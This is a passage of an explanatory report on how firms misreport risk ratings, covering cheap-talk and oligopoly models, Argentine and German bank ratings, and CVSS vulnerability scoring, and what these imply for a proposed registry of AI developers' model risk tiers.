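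In the example of the five models, this mistake benefits the developer of the most dangerous one. If readers treat silence as a 4 when the only silent model is a 5, that model looks one level safer than it is. The developer of model 4 then gains nothing by disclosing. Regulators and large customers are probably more suspicious than the players in a laboratory game. But they would see only a few new entries each year and would seldom learn how dangerous a silent developer's model had been, so they would get little of the feedback that seems to help. Shared credit registers, which many banks use, offer evidence from outside the laboratory.

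### When nobody can check a claim

The models discussed so far assume that firms can hide the truth but can't lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model covers cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the reader can't verify. Such messages can carry some information if the sender and the reader want roughly the same thing, but they become less precise as their interests diverge.

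Suppose a model's danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to treat each model according to its true danger, while the developer wants treatment suited to a model 10 points safer. For both, losses grow with the square of the error, so large errors matter much more than small ones. The developer can then credibly say only whether its model is above or below 70. The regulator treats a "low" model as a 35 and a "high" model as an 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is exactly at 70 would like the regulator to treat it as a 60, which is 25 points from either answer, so it has no preference between them. Developers with models below 70 prefer to say "low", and those with models above 70 prefer "high".

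With that gap between their interests, developers could convey at most two levels' worth of information, however many levels the registry offered. If the gap grew to 25 points or more, they could convey nothing.

Competitors have an especially strong reason to mislead each other. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, noted that earlier research on information sharing between competitors assumed that firms could verify each other's data. He dropped this assumption and proved that, in his model, firms able to send misleading information will always do so. The model has two firms selling the same product, and the price falls steadily as their total output rises. Each firm knows its own cost per unit but not its rival's. Both announce their costs and then choose how much to produce.

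Suppose both firms usually tell the truth and believe each other. Each firm would gain by announcing the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost. Its rival would expect a large supply of cheap goods and cut its own output, leaving the liar more of the market. Since both firms would announce the lowest cost regardless of the truth, neither has a reason to believe the other.

*Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example of how large the temptation to lie can be. The price is 3 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of either 0 or 2. Suppose neither firm can make more than 0.8 units. If two high-cost firms tell the truth, each produces a third of a unit and earns about 0.11. If one of them claims to have low costs, the other cuts its output to 0.1 units and the liar's profit almost doubles, to about 0.20.

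Goltsman and Pavlov quote Ziv's observation that firms' cost data sit in internal accounts that outsiders don't audit. Many of an AI developer's test results are just as private. Ziv also pointed out that contracts to punish false reports might violate antitrust law, which would be a problem for developers that tried to police a registry among themselves. The firms in Ziv's model always want to look stronger, but an AI developer might either exaggerate its model's abilities to discourage a rival or understate the danger to avoid restrictions. The result carries over only where all developers want readers to believe the same thing, whatever the truth is. A tier that triggers costly safeguards comes close to meeting this condition, since almost any developer would prefer to be below the threshold.

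One of Ziv's remedies is to attach to the announcement a cost that only an honest firm would want to pay. For instance, a firm could destroy some of its own money when it makes a favourable report. Ziv found that honesty would cost rivals much less if they paid each other instead of wasting the money. Even then, proving honesty sometimes costs more than the firms gain from sharing.

Goltsman and Pavlov propose using a neutral mediator. In their example, the firms privately report their costs to the mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that pretends to have low costs still leads its rival to produce less, but it no longer learns what the rival will do, so it has to guess how much to produce. If 80% of firms have low costs, a high-cost firm expects to earn about 0.030 by telling the truth and 0.029 by lying. This small advantage disappears if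 the share of low-cost firms falls below about 75%.

A registry keeper could use the same principle by collecting ratings privately and telling a developer about rivals' dangerous capabilities only if it had reported similar ones itself. A developer that understated its model's risk would then miss warnings it might need. This could help if developers value the warnings, but they are unlikely to accept a long delay to an important product just to avoid missing one.

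Economists have separately studied whether rivals would agree to share information at all, assuming it can be verified. In many of their models, firms decide before they know what they will learn, much as a developer might join a registry before testing its next AI model. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that firms reveal everything about matters specific to them, such as their own costs, and nothing about conditions that affect them all. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, likewise found that firms share nothing about uncertain demand.

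The same safety test can produce both kinds of information. The rating of Alder's new model is specific to Alder. A discovery that a common training method makes any large model better at hacking affects every developer. The theory suggests that Alder would be less willing to share that discovery, although it is the warning other developers need most. These economic models deal with costs, demand and profit, and leave out any concern about a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

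Sharing becomes more attractive if firms receive information only when they provide it. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, showed that such an arrangement for sharing information about demand can be stable and better for the firms than secrecy if their costs rise steeply enough as they produce more. A registry could follow this rule by showing confidential entries only to developers that file their own, which would encourage them to file something but wouldn't ensure that the entries were true.

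### A reporting game with fines

Someone outside the market can also punish false entries. Suppose Alder's model belongs in a high tier. An honest rating costs Alder $40 million in delays and extra safeguards. A false low rating costs nothing unless an auditor catches it, which happens with probability q and leads to a $100 million fine. Lying therefore costs 100q million dollars on average, so honesty costs no more than lying if q is at least 0.4.

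Competition raises this figure. If Birch has filed a low rating, some customers avoid Alder's model because it looks riskier, and Alder loses a further 20 in sales. An honest high rating now costs Alder 60, so q must reach 0.6. Alder faces the same pressure whether Birch's model is safer or Birch is lying.

Now suppose that Birch's model also belongs in the high tier, that q is 0.5, and that customers who avoid a high-rated model put off buying altogether.

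| Alder's entry | Alder's expected loss if Birch files high | Alder's expected loss if Birch files low |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest, high | 40 | 60 |
| False, low | 50 | 50 |

Alder and Birch each prefer to file honestly if they expect the other to do so, and to lie if they expect the other to lie. Either honest or false filing can therefore persist, depending on what the developers expect of each other. At detection rates between 0.4 and 0.6, a rumour that one developer is cheating could be enough to make the other cheat.

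Honest reporting is harder to sustain if customers who leave one developer go to the other. A developer that lies while its rival is honest then gains 20 in sales, which reduces its expected loss from 50 to 30. Each developer now does better by lying, whatever the other does. Both therefore lie and lose 50 each, when they would have lost 40 each if both had been honest. A developer now does better by being honest only if q is at least 0.6, even when its rival is honest.

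The larger the fine, the lower the chance of detection needed to keep a developer honest. If a developer stands to lose 60 by being honest, a 20% chance of detection is enough with a fine of 300. With a fine of 50, it would rather lie even if detection were certain. The fine therefore has to grow with the value of an early release, which can be very large for a frontier model.

Raising q to these levels may also be difficult, because an auditor has to show that the developer's own evidence supported a higher rating. Most of that evidence, if it exists, is inside the company.

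One developer's rating can also affect another's safeguards if the second has a rule like OpenAI's clause on rivals, which lets it loosen its safeguards when a rival does. Suppose Alder has a similar clause, and Birch is about to release a level 4 model with weak protection. If Birch files honestly, Alder may be able to relax its own safeguards and release its next model sooner. A false low rating would hide the information that allows Alder to do this. If Alder's earlier release takes 10 in sales from Birch, the cost of Birch's honest rating rises from 40 to 50, and q must reach 0.5 instead of 0.4.

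However, the clause reduces Alder's cost of reporting honestly. If weaker safeguards cut the cost of a high rating from 40 to 15, Alder will file honestly at any detection rate above 0.15. The registry's entry for Alder's model would then be more reliable, but the model would be less protected.

The detection rate also depends on how hard the auditor works. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models an AI race in which governments pay private regulators to oversee the companies. A company that skips safety precautions develops faster and usually reaches the market first, unless a regulator catches it and slows it down. Companies see how much effort the regulator makes before deciding whether to take precautions, and some take them only if the regulator has invested in good detection.

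Bova and colleagues warn against paying regulators only when they catch a company behaving unsafely. The same problem would arise if an auditor of ratings were paid only for finding false entries. Suppose a proper check costs the auditor 10 and each false entry it finds earns it 50. If the threat of detection makes every developer honest, the auditor finds nothing and loses 10 on each check. It stops checking properly, developers notice, and false entries return. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Doing the same for ratings would require someone to discover the auditor's mistakes, perhaps by repeating a sample of its checks.

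### How a rival's rating can change a developer's risk-taking

Even a registry of accurate ratings could increase risk if it showed developers how close their competitors were. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which teams race to build a powerful AI system. Precautions slow a team down, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner is. In the model, the danger can grow as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

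A simple version with two developers shows why. Each has a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. A developer's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the higher score wins. Neither developer gets any value from losing or from a disaster.

If developers know only their own capability, each does best to set its precautions at half that capability. Suppose Birch follows this rule. Its score is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5. If Alder has capability x and chooses precautions s, its chance of winning is 2(x − s), and its chance of winning safely is 2(x − s)s, which is highest when s is half of x. With a capability of 0.8, Alder chooses precautions of 0.4 and accepts a 60% risk of disaster if it wins.

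Now both developers learn from a registry that Birch's capability is 0.7. If Alder keeps its precautions at 0.4, its score is 0.4, and Birch can beat it while still taking some precautions. To be sure of staying ahead, Alder must cut its precautions to about 0.1, the size of its lead in capability, which raises the risk of disaster to 90%. If the registry had shown Birch at 0.2, Alder could have raised its precautions to 0.6, and the risk would have fallen to 40%.

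The registry makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer, but the average risk across all possible pairs of capabilities in this version is two thirds with or without it. If neither developer knew even its own capability, both would choose precautions of 0.5 and the risk would be 50%, which fits the warning that knowledge can increase danger.

The model is too extreme to give realistic probabilities. In practice, several AI developers can sell competing systems at once, a company that comes second can still make money, and some precautions make a product more attractive to customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language model agents in AI development races, also cautions that its idealised game does not fully model a real AI company. The prediction about close races is still relevant, because leading developers often release comparable models within months of each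 other.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues raised a similar concern about real developers. The paper's contributors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that sharing test results before a release could reveal coming product improvements to competitors, who might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Because dangerous capabilities tend to accompany general ability, a developer could also learn from a rival's results that it was falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. For this second effect, they cite a 2023 race model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager.

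Shevlane and colleagues still wanted developers to share worrying results, because this could stop others from training dangerous systems. They suggested that developers promptly report unexpected or important alignment problems, describing the training only in outline by default. For dangerous capabilities, developers would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds, which could be high enough to avoid giving away detailed information. They would hold back further results until deployment.

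Rivals would learn less about a developer's progress this way, but they would also get less warning. A report that a model has crossed a high threshold may arrive too late for a competitor about to cross it too, and it could show that competitor exactly how far behind it is. A registry probably reveals less to rivals when developers already publicise their progress, as OpenAI did when it announced a possible Critical rating for Astra several weeks before the release. It would reveal more if it included models that companies were keeping secret. For those models, a registry could send capability ratings to a government office first and share only urgent safety problems with competitors.

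## Credit registries and bank risk ratings

In many countries, banks already have to share risk ratings with their competitors through a public credit registry. This is a database, usually run by the central bank, in which lenders must enter their loans and often a rating of each borrower. Other lenders can look up a company there before lending to it.

Banks don't always set up a credit registry themselves. Sharing borrower information helps them avoid bad loans, but it also shows rivals which customers are worth poaching. Jappelli and Pagano (1999), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, found that governments were more likely to step in where the law protected creditors poorly and banks had not begun sharing on their own.

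A government can require banks to report to a credit registry, but it is harder to ensure that they report what they believe. The registry keeper can verify that a borrower missed a payment, but a risk rating is partly a loan officer's opinion, so a bank can change it without altering any fact.

### What Argentine banks did before rivals could look

Argentina set up its public registry in 1991. Each bank rated its borrowers from 1 (safest) to 5. Ratings of 3 and above depended mostly on how late a borrower was with payments, but a bank was free to choose between 1 and 2, and the choice didn't affect how much capital it had to hold. The choice still helped predict defaults. Over the following six months, 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted, compared with 21% of those rated 2.

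For years the central bank passed on ratings only for borrowers that owed more than $200,000 in total or were in default, because distributing data on everyone else cost too much. In April 1998 it announced that it would switch to CD-ROMs and release the records of roughly 540,000 smaller borrowers. It released them in July.

Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2016), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, looked for manipulation between April and July, when banks knew that rivals would soon read their ratings but couldn't yet see their rivals' ratings. Once a registry is open, a bank may legitimately change a rating because it has seen a rival's, but learning from rivals can't explain the changes banks made before then.

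Bad economic news could explain them. Giannetti and colleagues therefore compared 389 borrowers that owed between $150,000 and $200,000, whose ratings were about to become visible to rival lenders, with 1,375 that owed between $200,000 and $250,000, whose ratings were already visible. They followed both groups from January 1998 to June 1999.

Banks downgraded some of their best customers. Among the smaller borrowers with only one lender, 3.5% dropped from a 1 to a 2 during the gap, compared with about 0.25% of the larger ones. After adjusting for differences between banks and borrowers, the study's estimated increase in the chance of a downgrade was about 3 percentage points, when the average chance was 1.6%. Local banks, which tend to know their customers best, accounted for the entire increase. They were more likely to downgrade small firms, and firms in states where more branches competed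 for each borrower.

Banks did the opposite with weak borrowers that had several lenders. The chance that such a borrower moved up from a 2 to a 1 rose by about 9 percentage points, from 16% before the announcement. This time all kinds of banks did it, but not for weak borrowers with a single lender.

Suppose a local bank lends $180,000 to a sound firm at 14%, and a rival would offer 11% if it knew how sound the firm was. If the bank publishes a rating of 1, it may have to match the offer and lose $5,400 a year in interest, or lose the customer. If it publishes a 2, the firm appears to belong to a group in which a fifth of borrowers default, and the rival stays away. The firm can complain, but it can't prove that it deserves a better rating.

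Now suppose the bank has lent $60,000 to a shaky firm that owes the same amount to each of two other banks. If the bank publishes a 2, the other banks may call in their loans first because they expect it to pull out. The firm then fails, and the bank loses much of its $60,000. Publishing a 1 keeps the other banks calm. The bank hides its opinion of the sound firm because it fears that rivals will lend to it, and its opinion of the shaky firm because it fears that they will stop lending.

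Some ratings went up and others went down, so there was no general drift for a regulator to notice, although the central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month. Giannetti and colleagues found clearer evidence of misreporting: the ratings became worse at predicting defaults, when they should have become better if banks had only been correcting their records before publication. Before the announcement, smaller borrowers with one lender and a rating of 2 had a default rate about 27 percentage points higher than those given the same rating later, because the later group included sound firms. Among borrowers with several lenders, those rated 1 became slightly more likely to default.

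These estimates rest on few firms. Only about 134 of the smaller borrowers had a single lender, so 3.5% of them is about five firms. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any one estimate, because an economic shock could produce it only by hurting good borrowers with one lender while helping weak borrowers with several.

The wider registry still helped some borrowers. Foreign banks, which rely more on published data, took a larger share of lending to borrowers that had previously depended on one bank, and the shift away from local banks was concentrated among those with top ratings. Firms whose banks had downgraded them during the gap did not benefit and became more dependent on local lenders, so the downgrades served the banks' interests.

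Some lenders changed their loans as well as their ratings. In *Public information and coordination*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) studied the same reform and found that lenders cut credit to firms close to distress, even though they had learned nothing new about them, because they expected other lenders to react once the bad ratings came out. In a 2009 draft, Hertzberg and colleagues reported that the cuts began with the announcement, and that publication on average led to more defaults and a permanent fall in borrowing. Argentine banks seem to have responded to the fear of a run both by hiding their bad opinions and by getting their money out first.

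An AI registry would also have a period between its announcement and its first publication. A developer that expected to file a high risk tier in July might release its model in June, or repeat its tests until it got a lower result. Researchers could detect the changes in Argentina because the central bank had already collected ratings that banks expected to stay private. A new AI registry would have no baseline of this kind unless it collected confidential entries for a while before anyone announced that competitors would see them.

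### When a rating sets the bank's own capital

Rating a customer 2 instead of 1 cost an Argentine bank nothing directly, but a developer that places its own model in a high tier must pay for safeguards. Large banks are in a position closer to the developer's when their own risk estimates determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is money from shareholders rather than lenders, and it absorbs losses when loans go bad. A bank that needs less of it can lend more.

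Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, regulators put loans into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. This gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest loans in a class, since these paid more interest and needed no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and required more capital for loans with higher estimates.

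Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year against actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which left a lot of room for judgement.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German business loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, the 45 that applied to use their own models made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so during that period the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own risk estimates and others whose requirement was fixed. The bank reported an estimate for both kinds.

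Some firms had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default in the next year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower at the bank that had moved its loan, where they affected its capital requirement. If the bank still on the old system put the chance at 0.40%, the other would typically report about 0.3%. A cut of that size lowered the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

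The estimates were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate, according to a version of the paper that Behn and colleagues wrote for the European Central Bank. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. At the same banks, the estimates that had no effect on capital did not have this bias.

The banks seem to have known about risk they did not report. They charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, although their estimates showed no extra risk. Under-reporting was also worst where banks gained most from it, for instance at banks short of capital.

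Banks underestimated defaults mainly on new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, they underestimated 2010 defaults by about 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change, which doesn't fit with managers replacing figures with lower ones. Behn and colleagues think the models became less reliable once banks had a reason to want low results, and they don't allege fraud.

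A developer could understate an AI model's risk in much the same way, through a series of defensible choices about testing. Approving the method in advance would help less than it seems, because German supervisors had also approved the banks' models.

### Fifteen banks and the same loans

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates with each other instead of with later defaults. They used syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, because a borrower's chance of default shouldn't depend on which member of the syndicate estimates it. Their data came from fifteen banks' reports to US regulators on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013.

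For each loan, Plosser and Santos took the median of the banks' risk estimates and measured how far each bank was from it. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in reported risk between banks with little capital and those with plenty reached about 1 percentage point. For a typical loan, a gap that large could change the required capital by about a third.

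The link between low capital and low risk estimates also held within a single bank over time, so permanent differences in banks' attitudes to risk can't explain it. It was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a low estimate. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their own loans less well. These results suggest that the capital rules motivated the low estimates, although comparing banks can't establish which of them was right about a borrower.

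Plosser and Santos add that the cost of reporting high risk is one reason why voluntary disclosure doesn't unravel here, although the theory predicts that it would. They also warn that formal comparisons between banks could backfire, because a bank that knows regulators will compare its figure with others may report what it expects the others to report.

This method needs several raters for the same loan, but usually only the developer assigns a frontier model's tier. A registry could ask every developer to rate one common model, perhaps one with freely downloadable weights. Plosser and Santos cite a similar exercise in banking from 2012, in which Britain's Financial Services Authority compared banks' estimates for the same hypothetical set of loans.

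Such an exercise would show whether Alder's level 3 means the same as Birch's, but not whether Alder rates its own model honestly. Alder loses nothing by rating the common model accurately, just as German banks gave unbiased estimates where no capital was at stake.

### Limits on banks' own models

Basel III, the next version of the rules, keeps internal models but restricts banks' modelling choices and how much capital the models can save them. The main limit is an output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines required capital, with its own models and again with the standard method. Under the terms agreed in December 2017, the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and lowering its own estimates further would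 not reduce its required capital.

Under a floor, a bank can still understate its risks as long as the total stays above the minimum. A floor also penalises a bank whose loans are unusually safe. Colliard (2013), in *Rational blinders*, argues that a higher floor can even encourage optimistic risk estimates. In his model, tightening the rules to make up for unreliable estimates reduces lending, which leads more banks to adopt optimistic models.

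In a summary of an earlier draft, Behn and colleagues objected that Basel III added complexity to rules that banks already exploited, and they preferred simpler, more transparent rules. But Basel I's simpler rules, with their broad classes, encouraged banks to seek out riskier loans. Plosser and Santos put more weight on penalties for misreporting.

A registry of AI risk ratings could set a floor, a minimum tier based on something the developer can't easily adjust, such as an outside test result or the amount of computing power used in training. The developer could rate its model higher but not lower. However, computing power is a crude guide to danger, and a developer whose model was safer than its minimum tier implied would have to pay for safeguards it didn't need.

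### Checking ratings against what happens later

Bank ratings are easier to check than AI ratings because loans default often enough to compare actual defaults with predicted ones. Suppose a bank reports a 0.5% chance of default for each of 10,000 similar loans. If it is right, about 50 will default in a year, and luck alone will rarely move the count by more than 15. If 100 default, either the estimate was too low or the economy got worse. An investigator can separate these explanations by looking at comparable loans from the same year, as Behn and colleagues did.

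Suppose that five AI developers each report a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe when the true figure is 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 78% at the reported figure and 61% at the true one. After ten such years, an observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely would put only a 56% probability on the reported one. By then the models would be long out of use, and if a catastrophe did happen, any correction to the ratings would come too late for the people it harmed.

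A rating can also change the outcome it predicts. In Argentina, a bad rating could scare off lenders and help cause the default it predicted. A high risk tier for an AI system should have the opposite effect, because it triggers safeguards that may prevent the harm. An accurate warning can then look like a false alarm, and the developer may cite the lack of harm as a reason to lower the tier next time.

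Some checks don't require waiting for an outcome. German banks' interest rates revealed risks that their estimates left out, and a developer's behaviour could likewise reveal risks missing from its rating. If Alder enters level 2 but restricts its staff's access to the model as if it were level 4, an auditor should ask why. The restriction alone wouldn't prove under-rating, because Alder might just be protecting trade secrets.

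A registry could also collect predictions about smaller, more frequent events. When a developer files an entry, it could estimate the chance that outside testers will demonstrate a named ability, or defeat a named safeguard, within six months. Suppose Alder makes 30 such predictions at 5% each. One or two should come true. If six do, Alder was either very unlucky or too optimistic, because six or more would come true only about 0.3% of the time if its estimates were accurate and the events were independent.

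The predictions may not be independent, because a single new jailbreak could make several of them come true at once. A good record on small events wouldn't prove that a developer had judged the risk of a catastrophe correctly. Alder could also improve its score by giving the testers less time or weaker access, so the registry would have to set the terms of the tests before asking for predictions.

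## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

Software companies rate flaws in their own products in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register that their competitors can also read. CVE lists vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it, and gives each one a number, a short description and links to further reports. Each rating covers a single flaw, so it is a severity score rather than a risk tier. The scoring system was a model for the AI jailbreak scales of 2026.

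### Who lists and scores a flaw

The CVE program lets approved organisations, called numbering authorities, create entries. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 of them in mid-2025. Many are vendors, such as Microsoft, which numbers and describes flaws in its own products and can add a severity score. Others include security researchers, open-source projects, and platforms that pay outsiders to find flaws.

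The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a second register, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which imports the CVE entries. NVD analysts add details such as the affected products. Until April 2026, they also aimed to score every flaw themselves, even if the vendor had already scored it, which let readers compare the vendor's score with an outside one.

A high score usually harms a vendor much less than a high risk tier can harm an AI developer, because the vendor can keep selling the product. But the score can bring bad publicity and force customers to install a fix urgently. Some government mandates and payment card rules also rely on data from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A vendor therefore has some reason to score low. It also has a reason to score high, because customers who ignore a fix with a low score may blame the vendor when someone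 breaks in.

### How eight answers become a score

Most scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, a global association of security incident teams, has maintained since 2005. The studies below use version 3.1, from 2019. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and measures how severe a flaw is without considering any one customer's defences. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

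The scorer answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number. A real example is CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in runC. This program starts containers, which are sealed-off packages of software that share one host computer. The flaw let an attacker inside a container overwrite runC and take over the host. NVD analysts gave these answers:

| Metric | Question | NVD's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
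| Attack vector | From where can someone attack? | Local access | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Does the attack need special preparation or knowledge? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must another person do something? | Required | 0.62 |
| Scope | Can the damage spread past the component's own security boundary? | Changed (yes) | Selects the formula |
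| Confidentiality | How much secrecy does the victim lose? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How far can the attacker alter data? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker block use of the system? | High | 0.56 |

The calculation first combines the three kinds of loss:

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148

The impact formula for a flaw with changed scope then gives:

7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

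The first four answers in the table measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

Finally, the formula adds the two parts and multiplies by 1.08, again because the scope changed:

1.08 × (6.05 + 1.83) = 8.51

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 8.6, which is High.

The formula looks arbitrary, and the CVSS specification doesn't explain why one term is raised to the 15th power. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts first sorted real flaws into severity levels, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation to fit. Mell and colleagues tested the result by asking 12 experts to compare 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the flaws in NVD. The official scores differed from the nearest scale that fitted the experts' pooled judgement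 by 0.13 points on average and never by more than 0.40, so larger errors have to come from the eight answers entered into the formula.

### Why Red Hat and NVD scored one flaw differently

Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, scored the runC flaw at 7.7. It agreed with NVD on seven answers but rated the attack complexity High, meaning the attack was harder to carry out. That rating changes one number in the calculation from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers the second part from 1.83 to 1.05 and accounts for the whole difference between the two scores.

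Two other Linux vendors, SUSE and Canonical, also scored the flaw. Zhang and colleagues then asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to answer the same questions. All of them agreed on the other six metrics.

| Scorer | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
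| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and SUSE used a different description of the flaw from NVD and Canonical, and the wording probably influenced their ratings. The flaw may also have been harder to exploit on some systems, because vendors can enable different protections by default. The analysts ran their attack on Canonical's system and agreed with Canonical that it was easy. But they found that the attacker needed administrator rights inside the container, which none of the published scores reflected.

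The analysts' score and Red Hat's are both 7.7 only by coincidence, since the test contradicted Red Hat on two of the eight answers. Someone who saw only the scores would think the test had confirmed Red Hat's assessment. Readers can see the difference because FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it. An AI registry could likewise require developers to file the test results, baseline and conditions behind each tier.

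Every scorer rated the runC flaw High, but changing one answer in the scoring can move a flaw into another band. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, without privileges or anyone's help, and cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With unchanged scope, the flaw scores 9.8 (Critical) if the attack is easy and 8.1 (High) if it is hard. A bank that fixes Critical flaws within 3 days and High ones within 30 could stay exposed for 27 more days if the attack is rated hard.

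### Do vendors score their own flaws too low?

Zhang and colleagues compared severity scores for 44,180 flaws that both the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and a CVE numbering authority had scored by January 2025. For 194 of the 266 authorities, or 73%, the median entry differed from NVD's on at least one metric. Oracle, one of the authorities, agreed with NVD almost every time.

Whether vendors score flaws higher or lower than NVD is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report that vendors who disagree with NVD tend to score 1.2 points higher, based on a regression on 26,931 flaws with conflicting scores. But that figure compares vendors with the regression's baseline, which is itself about 1.5 points below NVD. Vendors therefore come out 0.2 to 0.3 points below NVD, depending on the length of the description. An earlier study of ten authorities by Coutinho and colleagues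 also found that NVD generally scored higher. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation in the gap, so it is a poor guide to any particular vendor.

A small gap in this direction would be consistent with either self-interest or honest scoring. NVD analysts said in interviews that they may assume the worst case when a description leaves out key information, whereas a vendor often knows whether the worst case is possible.

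The odds that a vendor disagreed with NVD about attack complexity were about 4.2 times those for other authorities. This difference could reflect honest corrections or misreporting. Vendors know best what an attack on their software involves, so an honest vendor would often correct an outsider's rating. But outsiders also find a vendor's rating of attack complexity hard to dispute, so a dishonest vendor could easily use it to lower a score.

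Zhang and colleagues also asked NVD, six numbering authorities and seven other experts why scores differ. The answers included sparse descriptions, human error, private information and unclear rules. Nobody seems to have mentioned self-interest, but few companies would volunteer that they score their own products leniently, and the invitation had told them there was "no right or wrong". The one financial motive the study suggests would raise scores, because people who report flaws for a reward may exaggerate the impact to qualify.

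The best evidence of honest ambiguity is that the same scorer often rates seemingly identical flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and affected product. Microsoft gave different answers within 75 of these groups, or 47%. NVD analysts, who had no stake in Microsoft's products, did so within 62 of them, or 39%. Some of these flaws may have differed in ways the description didn't mention, but that would also make them hard for anyone else to score.

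In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users, with an average of 6.5 years of scoring experience, to score four flaws each. One flaw lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw tested.

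Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of these gave different severity ratings. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who used the official documentation did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing a false answer about the attack vector because it produced the low score that felt right. A vendor could also choose false answers to produce a convenient score.

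These studies can't separate self-interest from ambiguity, but they show that honest scorers disagree often enough for a vendor to understate a score slightly without standing out. A persistent bias would show up only across many flaws. Suppose the gap between a vendor's score and NVD's normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the vendor starts scoring 0.3 points too low. Over 400 independent flaws, chance would typically move the average gap by only 0.05 points, so the shift would be obvious. A frontier developer that files four ratings a year would need a century to file 400.

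Even a clear shift wouldn't establish the motive. A better test would resemble the German bank study, comparing scores from the same vendor when a high score would hurt the vendor and when it wouldn't.

### Why a vendor can't easily bury a flaw

Outsiders can find and report flaws that a vendor would rather not disclose. They usually do so through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, the finder can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the vendors and helps them agree on a date to publish the flaw. Until then, everyone involved keeps it secret while the vendors prepare a fix. When this embargo ends, the vendors release the fix, and they or CERT/CC publish the details with a CVE number.

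CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It can choose another date, for instance if criminals are already using the flaw. Suppose it first contacts a vendor on 10 March. If the vendor has a fix by 14 April, it can publish its own description and score alongside the fix. If the vendor does nothing, customers learn about the flaw from CERT/CC on 24 April.

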